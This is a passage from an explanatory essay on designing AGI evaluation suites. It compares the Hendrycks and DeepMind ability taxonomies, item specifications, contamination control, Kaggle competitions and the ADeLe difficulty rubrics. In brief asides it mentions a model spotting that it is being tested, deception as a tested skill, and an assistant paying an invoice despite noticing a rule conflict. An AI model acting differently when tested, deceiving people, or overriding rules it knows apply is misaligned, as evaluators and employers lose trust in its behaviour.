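The zero for long-term memory storage is more informative. The testers show a system something new, such as a limerick, a face with a name, or a 3,000-word story, then ask about it in a separate session after a delay, with external tools such as web search switched off. A language model's network normally stops changing when training ends, so it retains nothing from one conversation to the next. People work around this by pasting everything relevant into the model's context window, the text it can consider at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such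 workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

Leading language models in 2025 typically had top marks in mathematics but could not form new memories, a profile that would indicate a neurological disorder in a person. The critics' complaint that separate scores add little is therefore weaker for machines than for people. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten abilities equally and average them. They give no extra weight to fluid reasoning, which strongly predicts people's performance on other tests, because they doubt that it does the same for AI systems. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions the averaging.

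Ten of the 30 points in the rise from 27 to 57 percent came from visual and auditory processing, on which GPT-4 scored zero because the version tested couldn't take in or produce images or sound. Another 17 came from mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing. Long-term memory and speed contributed nothing.

These scores are for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), the only models listed on the project's website in August 2026. There appears to be no published score for any 2026 model. Some of the gaps have probably closed. For example, GPT-5 failed the card-sorting test, but GPT-6 Astra later did well on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as related. But the card-sorting test is worth only one point out of 100, and nobody has repeated the memory tests, so it would be a mistake to estimate a new total from results like this.

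Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, has made a forecast that could be checked against such a total. In Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), he gave a 50 percent chance that some system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. The article's subtitle described AI as already halfway to AGI. It is halfway in points, but there is no reason to think each point takes equal time or effort, and the remaining ones include all ten for storing memories.

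### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), from Google DeepMind, bases a different list on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thinking, as well as test scores. This evidence can separate abilities that correlations between test scores would group together. For example, some people with amnesia can still learn a new skill through practice without remembering the practice sessions. That suggests that learning skills and learning facts are distinct abilities, even if healthy people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

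The taxonomy has eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which require several of the basic faculties at once. The right-hand column gives rough equivalents in *A Definition of AGI*:

| Faculty | What it includes | Nearest match in *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Seeing, hearing, taking in text | Visual and auditory processing; reading |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, actions and internal thoughts | Writing; voice; moving a pointer |
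| Attention | Staying focused, ignoring distractions, noticing the unexpected | No separate entry |
| Learning | Forming concepts; learning by practice, reward or watching others | Long-term memory storage |
| Memory | Keeping facts, events, skills and intentions; forgetting what is outdated | General knowledge; both long-term memory abilities |
| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, analogy, finding the best explanation | On-the-spot reasoning; mathematics |
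| Metacognition | Knowing one's limits, judging confidence, catching errors | Partly covered by tests for invented facts |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habits, switching tasks, working memory | Planning; adaptation; working memory |
| Problem solving (composite) | Solving new problems in mathematics, coding, science and daily life | On-the-spot reasoning; mathematics |
| Social cognition (composite) | Reading social cues, understanding other minds, cooperating, negotiating | Theory of mind, and parts of other abilities |

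This list better covers abilities that nearly everyone has, such as detecting motion, telling where a sound comes from, and remembering to buy milk when you reach the shop. Healthy adults differ little on some of these, so they would be of little use in an intelligence test.

The boundaries between faculties are looser, however. Arithmetic and basic algebra belong to reasoning, while harder mathematics belongs to problem solving. Working memory belongs to executive functions, although it also depends on memory and attention. Burnell and colleagues say that learning and memory may be hard to separate in practice. They have no statistical rule for deciding when two abilities are the same, so a single weakness could lower a system's scores on several faculties.

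The taxonomy is also largely untested. Burnell and colleagues show profiles of hypothetical systems but give no scores for real ones. They report large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Their list also goes furthest beyond the CHC-based one in attention, metacognition and most of social cognition. Builders who follow CHC theory can adapt tests that psychologists have refined for decades, while those who follow DeepMind's taxonomy would have to write many of their own.

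The two lists treat speed differently. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as a tenth of general intelligence, and time that a model spends "thinking" about a simple question counts against it. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters, since a self-driving car has to spot a hazard in time, and a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. But they would measure response times across all the faculties rather than count speed as a faculty itself, because it also depends on hardware and network connections. This seems the better choice for machines, because an engineer can raise a model's speed score by running it on faster chips, without improving any of its other abilities, which isn't possible with a person.

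Burnell and colleagues treat metacognition as a full faculty. They would test whether a system knows what it can and can't do, whether its confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it notices and corrects its own errors. A model that reports 90 percent confidence in each of 1,000 answers but gets only 700 right, for example, is badly overconfident. CHC theory has no broad ability of this kind, and intelligence tests seldom ask people how sure they are. The closest match in *A Definition of AGI* is a set of questions that can lead a system to invent facts, such as one about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place. To earn the 4 percent of the score allotted to this, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5 percent of the questions in a benchmark of short factual questions. A system could pass by declining to answer whenever it had the slightest doubt,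 even if it was poor at judging which of its answers were right.

The proposals differ most in the weight they give to social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues give 2 percent of the total score to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. A typical question is whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of Pringles is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. GPT-5 received the full 2 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues place other social skills under other abilities, such as recognising facial expressions under visual processing. Burnell and colleagues would also test cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception, and note that the last two could be harmful. A system could therefore score 100 percent on *A Definition of AGI* without being tested on negotiation.

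Where the lines fall can affect a total as much as what is on the list. Older versions of CHC theory treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability, and DeepMind's taxonomy also has a single faculty for memory. Suppose the graders had merged those two abilities, left out speed, and given the remaining eight equal weight. GPT-5's score for long-term memory would have been 4 out of 20, or 20 percent, and its total would have been:

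(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 20 + 40 + 60) / 8 = 65%

That is eight points higher, with no change in the model or in its answers.

### The case for using a human map

Both proposals rely on much the same argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An AGI can do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do.
2. People do those tasks by combining a limited number of abilities.
3. Psychologists have identified these abilities well enough to test them.
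4. A system that is weak in one of them will fail at some tasks that people can do.

A suite should therefore test every ability on the map. A weakness in any one would then count as evidence that a system is not AGI.

The starting point is a definition, so one can reject it only by arguing that something else would be more useful to measure. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", because there is no reason to think that people are the most intelligent things possible. Even if he is right, the human level can still matter a great deal in practice. One reason, which Todd gives in *Do we already have AGI?*, is that an AI system with narrower abilities than people will remain a tool that makes them more productive. Hendrycks and colleagues give the simpler reason that people are the only example of general intelligence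 available to study.

Psychologists have not fully settled which abilities there are. Two groups started from human psychology within six months of each other and produced lists that disagree about speed, metacognition and attention. Burnell and colleagues accept that many debates in cognitive science remain unsettled, and present their taxonomy as a starting point. Test builders can tolerate this uncertainty if they include abilities they are unsure about. Testing an unnecessary ability wastes some time and may distort the total score, but that is better than leaving out an ability and perhaps letting a serious weakness go unnoticed.

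Which abilities to test depends largely on whether a weak ability leads to failures at real tasks. A system might compensate in ways that people can't. A program with a poor memory for facts can search the web, and one that forgets everything between sessions can read its own notes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that searching a database is no substitute for a memory that takes in experience and changes with it. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including any built-in tools, and would judge its memory by how well it keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. They acknowledge that if a system can look up a historical event online, a question about that event no longer tests its memory.

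Researchers could partly settle this by giving several systems both the ability tests and a set of long real-world projects, then checking whether the systems with low memory scores fail where memory should matter. Burnell and colleagues say that this kind of work still needs to be done. If a system that kept good notes but had no other long-term memory did as well as people on month-long projects, a score of zero for memory storage would be a poor reason to deny that it was AGI.

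Another objection is that machines may lack the divisions between abilities that people have. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, made this point about language to Musser. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language is a distinct faculty in people. He argued that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. If so, scoring the two separately might imply a division that the machine doesn't have.

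Burnell and colleagues can answer this because their taxonomy describes what a system can accomplish, not how. A score for reasoning then means only that the system did well on tasks that people solve by reasoning. That is enough to check whether it can do what people can do, but not for diagnosis, the other use both groups have in mind. When a person does badly on several memory tests, a psychologist can infer a memory problem and predict other failures from it. To infer the same about a machine, we need evidence that its scores cluster in a similar way, which the human data can't provide.

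Machines may also have abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention perceiving with lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and generating images directly. They expect more such abilities to emerge and plan to add them to later versions. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, already give 3 percent to generating pictures and videos, although people can do this only in imagination or with tools. They defend it as a proxy for turning abstract ideas into new visual ones. This fits badly with their definition, since a well-educated adult is no less generally intelligent for being unable to produce a realistic video of a grizzly bear catching a fish.

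Text is a harder case because people read with their eyes or fingers, while language models receive text as numerical codes for words and parts of words. The model doesn't have to pick out letters on a page, but the encoding also helps explain why models have had trouble with spelling. In such cases, Burnell and colleagues sensibly suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on the page. The test then compares how well each understands the text, regardless of how they receive it.

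Abilities that people lack don't affect whether a system is AGI, because the definition requires only that the system can do what people can, but they matter for other decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate names to several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could design and produce a new pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could run sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. A system might be able to do either and still score zero on a test of remembering a phone number, so governments and companies would need separate tests for those dangers.

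## Assembling a task library

Once builders have chosen the abilities to test, they need a task library, which is a stock of tasks that require those abilities and from which they draw the suite. It can contain finished items (single questions, puzzles or tasks) or just instructions for making them. Publishers of aptitude tests have a fairly settled routine for producing items. They define the ability, write a specification for the items, produce many more than the test needs, try them out on volunteers, discard the ones that don't work and keep the rest secret. Builders of an AGI suite can follow the same routine, but machines have more ways to pass an item without having the ability, and it is much harder to keep the items away from them.

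### Writing an item specification

An item specification describes what the items should have in common and how they may differ, in enough detail for two people to write similar tests from it independently. Take prospective memory, which Burnell and colleagues define as the ability to remember a planned action when its cue arises. Psychologists often test it by giving people some absorbing work and an instruction to follow at some point during that work. An illustrative specification might look like this:

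| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Ability | Carrying out a planned action when its cue appears, without a reminder |
| Background work | Filing 200 customer emails, one at a time, into five folders |
| Instruction | Appears once, before the first email: if a customer mentions a wedding, flag the email as well as filing it |
| What varies | Number of emails before the first cue (10, 50 or 150); how plain the cue is ("our wedding" or "we say our vows on Saturday") |
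| What stays fixed | Wording of the instruction; 10 cues per test; the folders; the rule on taking notes; no feedback |
| Score | Share of cue emails flagged, minus share of other emails flagged |
| Comparison version | The same emails, with the instruction visible throughout |

The subtraction prevents a system from passing by flagging every email. Such a system would catch all 10 cues but also flag the other 190 emails, and would score 1 − 1 = 0. A system that flags 8 of the cues and 19 of the other emails scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

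The comparison version helps show why a system fails. If a system scores 0.95 with the instruction in view and 0.60 without it, the problem is probably memory. If it scores 0.62 and 0.60, it probably has trouble recognising emails about a wedding, and its memory may be fine.

It is harder to foresee how a system could succeed without the ability. Most obviously, the instruction could stay in the context window throughout, as if a person had taped it to the screen. To test memory over longer periods, the builders would have to split the emails across separate sessions. Even then, the model could rely on a to-do list kept by its harness instead of remembering the instruction. Burnell and colleagues would accept a list that comes with the system, but would then let the people in the comparison use the same tools.

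Other shortcuts are easier to miss. If all the other emails are about late parcels, one about a wedding will stand out and may prompt the action by itself, so the set needs some equally odd emails that require no action. A model trained on descriptions of memory experiments may treat a strange instruction before a tedious job as the real test, which is a reason to vary the setting. Some items instead put the model at an unfair disadvantage. A model without a clock cannot follow the instruction "Flag the first email after three o'clock" unless each email has a time stamp.

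### Five requirements, and a trial on people

Burnell and colleagues set five requirements for the tasks in a suite:

- **Targeted.** Some tasks should isolate each ability, because otherwise a low score doesn't reveal which ability is weak.
- **Held out.** The test items should be private. A system that has already seen the solutions, or strategies for finding them, can pass without much general intelligence.
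- **Independently verified.** A third party should audit both the tasks and the results so that other people can trust them. This matters all the more when a company such as Google both designs tests and sells models.
- **Varied in difficulty for people.** The suite needs tasks at the limit of human ability, but also tasks that people find easy and machines find hard.
- **Varied in format.** The quirks of one format can raise or lower scores by themselves, for people as well as machines. A model that remembers instructions about emails but not about a card game may have learned something about emails.

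The second and third requirements conflict somewhat. An auditor has to see the items, so every audit adds people who could leak them.

The fourth requires a trial, because builders are poor judges of how hard their own items are for other people. The trial also exposes faulty items. Suppose 300 volunteers take a draft test, and the builders compare the 100 highest scorers with the 100 lowest. An item that 90 of the top group and 40 of the bottom group get right is probably sound. If 35 of the top group and 60 of the bottom group get it right, the item is probably ambiguous or has a wrong answer key. Publishers of human tests usually also drop items that everyone gets right, but an AGI suite should keep some of these.

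A very small trial can rule out impossible items but does little more. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between 2 and 10 people attempted each task in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and people could solve every task without training. The share of people who could solve each task is less clear. If two people try a puzzle and both succeed, that share might still be only 22 percent, because two successes in a row would then happen about one time in 20 (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05).

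Faulty items also end up in published tests. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, had wrong answers in its key, redundant questions and a lopsided choice of topics. Google DeepMind and Google Research produced SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question benchmark, to fix these problems.

### Keeping items out of the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in an AI system's training data. Burnell and colleagues note that many of the best existing benchmarks are at risk because they are fully public. Builders therefore often publish a few sample items and keep the rest private.

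The ARC-AGI-3 competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, shows how strictly test items can be kept secret. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes one entry, explains that the entrant's program runs in a sealed container on a single graphics processor, with no network connection and nine hours to play all of the games. The entrants never see the games, and the program can't send them anywhere. Nobody outside OpenAI can test GPT-6 Astra this way, because the model runs on OpenAI's servers and testers have to send the items there. The company can promise not to train on them, but testers can't easily check.

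Scores can reveal information about a private test set even when its items stay secret. In 2025, 1,455 teams sent 15,154 entries to the ARC Prize competition, or about ten per team. Suppose a team submits ten variants of a program, each of which would solve half of all such puzzles in the long run. On a private set of 100 puzzles, their scores will vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the ten will be about 58 on average, and the team will report that one. Organisers can avoid this bias by basing the final ranking on a second set of puzzles on which no one has received feedback.

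Keeping items secret also doesn't stop developers from practising on the same kind of item. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2's private set rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. This is a very large gain on puzzles the programs had not seen, but entrants knew what sort of puzzle to expect and had a year to prepare. The scores alone therefore can't show how much of the gain would carry over to a different kind of reasoning test. Because a private set keeps solutions out of training but can't keep out the strategies that worry Burnell and colleagues, test builders need new kinds of task as well as new items.

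Another way to avoid contamination is to test a system on work that appeared after its training data ends. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) borrows this idea from forecasting, where data scientists fit a model to data from before a certain date and test it on what happened afterwards. Its example is the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined earlier work by many researchers and needed no experiments. A tester would give a system the same earlier work and see whether it could produce something equivalent. The system must have trained only on material from before the paper came out, which rules out every current commercial model. Someone would have to train a new one on much less text, and it might fail only because it had too little. It is cheaper to wait for new problems to appear after a model's training has ended, though these go out of date with the next model.

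### A fixed dataset or a list of specifications

A fixed dataset gives every system the same items, so results are easy to repeat and compare. Two laboratories that test the same model with the same harness should get nearly the same score, and a model from 2026 can take the same test that a model took in 2024. But a high score becomes a little harder to trust each year, because training data keep growing and are more likely to include the test items.

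A list of specifications, like the one in *A Definition of AGI*, lets graders replace a leaked test without changing the definition, but it makes results less repeatable. Suppose two graders each write 100 items from the same specification, and the same model gets 70 percent on one set and 62 percent on the other. The standard error of the difference is about 6.7 points, so the 8-point gap could easily be due to the choice of items. The uncertainty is larger if the graders also interpreted the specification differently.

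When publishers of aptitude tests replace an old version, they often carry some of its items over into the new one. A similar method could help detect contamination. If a model scores eight points lower on the new items than on the old ones, either the new items are harder or the model had memorised the old ones. Testing people who have seen neither set can separate these explanations. If they also score eight points lower on the new items, those items are harder. If they do equally well on both, contamination is more likely. This works only if the old items stay in use for a while, and each use with a commercial model exposes them again.

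Builders can recover some of the repeatability by writing a program that generates the items. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a planning test built this way, in which a model draws up shift schedules for employees. The program generates problems with 105 to 3,360 slots, and optimisation software computes the best possible answer to each, so a model gets a score from 0 to 100 without human grading. Average scores across the models fell from 81.5 on small schedules to 28.6 on large ones. Anyone with the program and its settings could recreate the same items or make new ones of the same size.

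A generated item still needs a good specification. A model that can run code could pass by calling the same optimisation software, which would show skill with tools but little planning. A 3,360-slot schedule also takes a very long answer, so some of the drop may come from mistakes in writing it out. Human scores would help here too, but the test doesn't include any.

### Google DeepMind's hackathon

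*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues that testers of generative AI need a steady supply of new tasks designed to avoid leakage, and that competitions can provide it. On 17 March 2026, Google DeepMind launched a Kaggle competition to collect new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five abilities for which Burnell and colleagues said good tests were scarcest. The $200,000 in prizes consisted of $10,000 for each of the top two entries per ability and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. Entrants had until 16 April, which is very little time to write a test, try it on a good sample of people and revise it.

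One of the two prizes for executive functions went to Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. *Designing Games for LLMs* is the designer's account of creating them. In half of the games, the player gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. In the other half, the player sends creatures into battle and has to find out which ones are strong against which, and in some versions the rules later change. In one farm game, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku spent five days of game time on a farm it could no longer finish, and kept building even after writing that this was a mistake.

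*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* sensibly recommends that such games have simple rules, so that a player doesn't fail because of complexity, and one clearly best strategy that requires the ability being tested. But to save computing costs, its farm game awards a win as soon as the model switches to the right plan. Models that switched almost always went on to win, but the test no longer measures whether they stick to the plan, which is also an executive function.

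Turn Bench's human data came from five people, all of whom found the battle games trivial. That is useful evidence that the games are playable, but five people are too few to estimate percentiles.

One of the $25,000 prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. It is unclear whether GAUGE included human data. The article is an opinion piece, mostly about another winning entry that commenters on the forum Hacker News accused of being AI-written. Even if they are right about the text, the test could still be good, and someone would have to check the items and try them on people to find out.

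Uncertainty is hard to test because a model can learn to state a plausible level of confidence without acting on it. Turn Bench's designer considered a betting game to get around this. Suppose a right answer wins 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0. A player who is right with probability *p* gains by answering only if:

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > 0.75

The tester can vary the stakes and infer the model's confidence from its choices, provided the model tries to maximise its expected score. People may not do this, since many dislike losses, so the same bets could imply different levels of confidence in people and machines. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) is properly cautious about this kind of test, and its subtitle describes its five measures of confidence as "not a validated metacognition scale".

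Someone also has to maintain the tests after the prizes are awarded. Nicholas Kang, who manages Kaggle's benchmarks product, estimates that more than ten new benchmarks appear every day, according to AI Engineer's summary of a 2026 talk. When researchers move on to their next project, a benchmark's results often stop including the models people use. Google DeepMind has continued to collect tasks. In November 2026 it offered another $50,000 for tasks that leading models still get wrong, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

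### Libraries made from human games

Games are a good source of items because people have already made so many. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose to measure general intelligence by how well a system learns to play any game that people might design for one another. They argue that games are small versions of real activities and draw on nearly every human skill. They started with the top games in Apple's App Store in 15 countries and on the gaming platform Steam, and kept popular ones with high ratings. They then used a language model to remove games that take more than a few minutes, can't be scored or, like poker, need special knowledge, which left 100 games.

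Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each game to a common specification. A player must be able to control the game with the keyboard alone and pause it at any time. The score has to rise with progress, the levels have to get harder, and the player must have enough lives to learn from mistakes. Automatic tests found bugs, and then a researcher went through an average of 4.7 rounds of playing the game and asking the model for changes. The whole process took about 30 minutes per game. Ying and colleagues published 10 percent of the games and kept the rest private.

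The GameStore also included human data from the start, unlike many of the libraries above. The data come from 106 paid online participants, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. That makes 1,060 plays, or between ten and eleven per game, which is enough for a rough median but not for the 90th or 99th percentile. By contrast, Google's Game Arena, described in Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, has models play one another, so it ranks models without showing how they compare with people.

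The best of seven models, which included GPT-5.2 and others now well out of date, scored 8.5 against a human median of 100. This figure needs some care. Ying and colleagues raised every score below 1 to 1 and then took the geometric mean, which punishes very low scores heavily. A system that equalled the median person on 60 games and got nowhere on the other 40 would have an overall score of:

100^0.6 × 1^0.4 ≈ 16

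The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 percent of the games, which greatly lowers their total score. On most of the others, they typically reached 10 to 30 percent of the human median, even though the game paused every second to let them think and the people had no such pauses.

The method can produce new items quickly, but only for games that a language model can program and people can learn in minutes. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their first 100 games are mostly casual, and they want to add longer games and games that require more complex social reasoning. Choosing popular games also risks contamination. A game with thousands of reviews probably has guides and walkthroughs online, so a model's training data may include a good strategy even though the game's code is new.

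### Puzzles or real work

Hawkins would prefer to test whether a system can reliably do the work that an employer would give it, rather than build a suite from artificial tasks. He argues that AI researchers have used their intuitions about intelligence to invent such tasks, with poor results. When a machine succeeds at one, people look at how it did so and often decide that the task didn't require intelligence.

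One of Hawkins's proposals is a simulated office job. The system has to process documents from an inbox according to the rules in a manual, and in a few cases the rules conflict. A good worker would then ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. He varies how much help the system gets. In the easiest version, the prompt identifies the two rules that may conflict and explains what to do. In the next, it only identifies the rules, and in the hardest, it just tells the system to follow the manual.

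Realistic tasks also have weaknesses. They take a long time, they are often hard to grade, and a failure can have many causes. An assistant that pays an invoice it should have held may have misread the invoice, forgotten the rule, or noticed the conflict and paid anyway. Burnell and colleagues reply that tests of separate abilities help to explain failures and improve models, while tests of real work help people make decisions about using a system and predict its economic effects.

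That is a good reason to have both, but it doesn't settle which should count for more when someone claims to have built AGI. Hawkins has the stronger case here, because the claim is about the tasks people can do. Decades of research link people's test scores to their success at work, as Turn Bench's designer points out, but there is little comparable research on language models. A high score on puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a job nobody has tested it on, though a low score on puzzles that nearly everyone can solve is still good evidence that the model isn't AGI.

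Builders can also put a diagnostic test inside a realistic one. The email task above is close to Hawkins's office job, and it has a version with the instruction in view and one without. If an assistant handles weddings correctly for the first 50 emails and misses them after 150, an employer learns not to rely on it for a full day's work, and its developers learn to work on its memory first.

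## Writing scoring rubrics for each level

Test builders use the word "rubric" for two things. Graders use an answer rubric to judge how good an answer is, for example by giving two marks for a sound method and one for the correct result. Annotators use a demand rubric to rate how much of an ability an item requires, no matter who answers it or how well.

A test suite that reports levels needs both a demand rubric, which rates how difficult each item is, and an answer rubric, which scores the responses. If two models each get 70 percent on reasoning tests, but one test was much harder, answer rubrics alone will make the models look equal. A demand rubric alone can be used to place an item at level 4, but not to decide whether a model's half-right essay solves it.

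### Eighteen scales of demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) has the most developed demand rubrics. It takes 16,108 text items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks and gives each item a level on each of 18 scales. The resulting set of items is called the ADeLe battery, for "annotated demand levels".

Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, modelling other people's minds, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge of natural sciences, social sciences, formal sciences such as mathematics, applied sciences such as medicine, and everyday life. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, cover what makes an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality measures how unlikely it is that something similar has appeared in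 books or online, and volume measures how long a competent person would need to read and complete the item. For example, someone who gets 95 percent of easy sums right will get ten in a row right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), although ten sums need no more mathematical skill than one. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess fails, which is 75 percent for a question with four options.

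Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), and its rubric describes each level and gives three example items for it. For each annotation, OpenAI's GPT-4o received a rubric and an item, reasoned step by step, and returned a whole number. It produced 289,944 annotations. Human annotators needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on a single scale, so one person would have needed at least 2,900 hours for the whole battery.

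Five of the paper's authors checked a sample of 900 items, with three of them rating each item. They discussed items on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no more agreement than random ratings would produce. Before the discussion, the human raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83. On a six-level scale, two ratings one level apart score 0.83 on this index, so even with these averages, ratings could typically differ by about one level. The human raters also knew the project well, and outsiders might agree less.

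GPT-4o was both the annotator and one of the 15 models tested, so its own weaknesses may have shaped the levels. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) repeated the annotation with DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different company. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus nearly as well as GPT-4o did (0.83), and its levels predicted the models' successes about equally well.

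The annotations also help builders check the items in a task library. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that the same model can score above 90 percent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 percent on another because the tests require such different amounts of reasoning.

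### Reading an ability from a curve

Scoring a model on one of the scales takes four steps:

1. Keep only the items on which no other demand is higher than the one being scored. An item at level 3 for natural science and level 5 for logic is no use for scoring knowledge of science, because a model might fail it through poor logic.
2. Work out the share of the remaining items that the model gets right at each level.
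3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to those shares.
4. Read off the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent. That is the model's ability score.

The idea comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that place people's ability and test items' difficulty on one scale. Here, however, each AI model's score depends only on its own results.

For example, 3,785 items were suitable for scoring Meta's Llama-3.1-405B on natural science. The model got 62 percent of them right, and its ability score was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that padding the test with many copies of its level 5 items would lower the model's average to below 40 percent but wouldn't change its success rate at each level, so its ability score would stay the same. This stability is an advantage over percentages and percentiles.

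However, an ability of 4.3 doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with level 4 items. Suppose the curve has this form, where *d* is the level of the item:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − 4.3))

The model would then succeed on 57 percent of level 4 items and reach 90 percent only at about level 2.1. Builders could fairly report either 4.3 or 2.1 as its level, so they need to state which success rate defines a level. A 50 percent standard makes sense for comparing models, but a 90 percent standard is a better measure of whether a system can do what people do reliably.

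Scores above 5 are less certain. The battery has few items that hard, so when a model gets more than half of the level 5 items right, its curve crosses 50 percent beyond the data. The fitting procedure assumes that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20 and gives that assumption half of the total weight. This affected the best model tested, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, which got 84 percent of the battery right. It would affect current models much more. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for items that now get the top label.

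### Do the levels predict success?

If the levels capture what makes items hard, they should help to predict which items a model will fail. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the 19 numbers for each item. They measured its success mainly by AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen item that the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They compared it with a language model trained to predict success from the item's text, and the 2026 supplement adds a predictor that uses only GPT-4o's rating of each item's overall difficulty from 1 to 5:

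| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model reading the text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Microsoft describes the method as about 88 percent accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of predictions that were correct.

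The detailed levels predict better than a single rating, but their lead shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks. New benchmarks are the better guide for an AGI suite because its results are meant to apply to untested tasks. Some of the predictive power also has little to do with ability. Zhou and colleagues report that atypicality, volume and unguessability alone reach 0.74 on familiar tasks.

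### What a level means in people

Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean the same thing on every scale, so they tied levels to the share of people who could solve an item. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can solve an item at level *l*, which is one in ten at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 1,000 at level 4. They based the rule on how many people reach each stage of education and then extended it to the other scales.

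They also give a more exact definition, which makes sense if an item's level is the smallest *l* for which a random group of 10^*l* people would contain at least one solver 95 percent of the time. (The 2025 paper has "highest", but a larger group is always more likely to contain a solver.) For an item to be at level 3, a group of 1,000 has to be large enough and a group of 100 too small. If *p* is the share of people who can solve it:

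1 − (1 − *p*)^1000 ≥ 0.95, so *p* ≥ 0.003

1 − (1 − *p*)^100 < 0.95, so *p* < 0.03

Level 3 therefore covers items that 0.3 to 3 percent of people can solve. By the same calculation, level 2 runs from 3 to 26 percent, level 1 from 26 to 95 percent, and level 0 covers anything easier.

The verbal rubrics don't always fit this rule. The 2025 paper suggests the Sally–Anne task as a possible level 4 item for modelling other minds. In the task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. By the rule, about one person in 1,000 should get this right, but most children can by age five.

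Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, used published results from school assessments and reasoning tests to test the rule that the share of people who can solve an item falls tenfold with each level. They annotated the test items with the ADeLe rubrics and had language models estimate, from each sample's results and demographics, what share of the world's population would solve each item. That share fell about 32-fold per level for volume, 17-fold for attention and 5-fold for knowledge, and hardly at all for comprehension. Going up two levels would therefore cut the share about 290-fold for attention (17²) but only about 26-fold for knowledge, so a profile that shows level 4 on both scales may not represent equal ability relative to the world's population.

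The exact multipliers depend heavily on the language models' estimates, which nobody can check directly because no test has sampled the whole world. Romero and colleagues tested whether the models could estimate a full sample's results from a subgroup's. On one set of reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, it was 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates also correlated less well with the true results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroup's unadjusted results did (about 0.83). This evidence is strong enough to reject a single multiplier for all scales, but too weak to support a precise multiplier for each of the 18 scales.

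### An illustrative rubric

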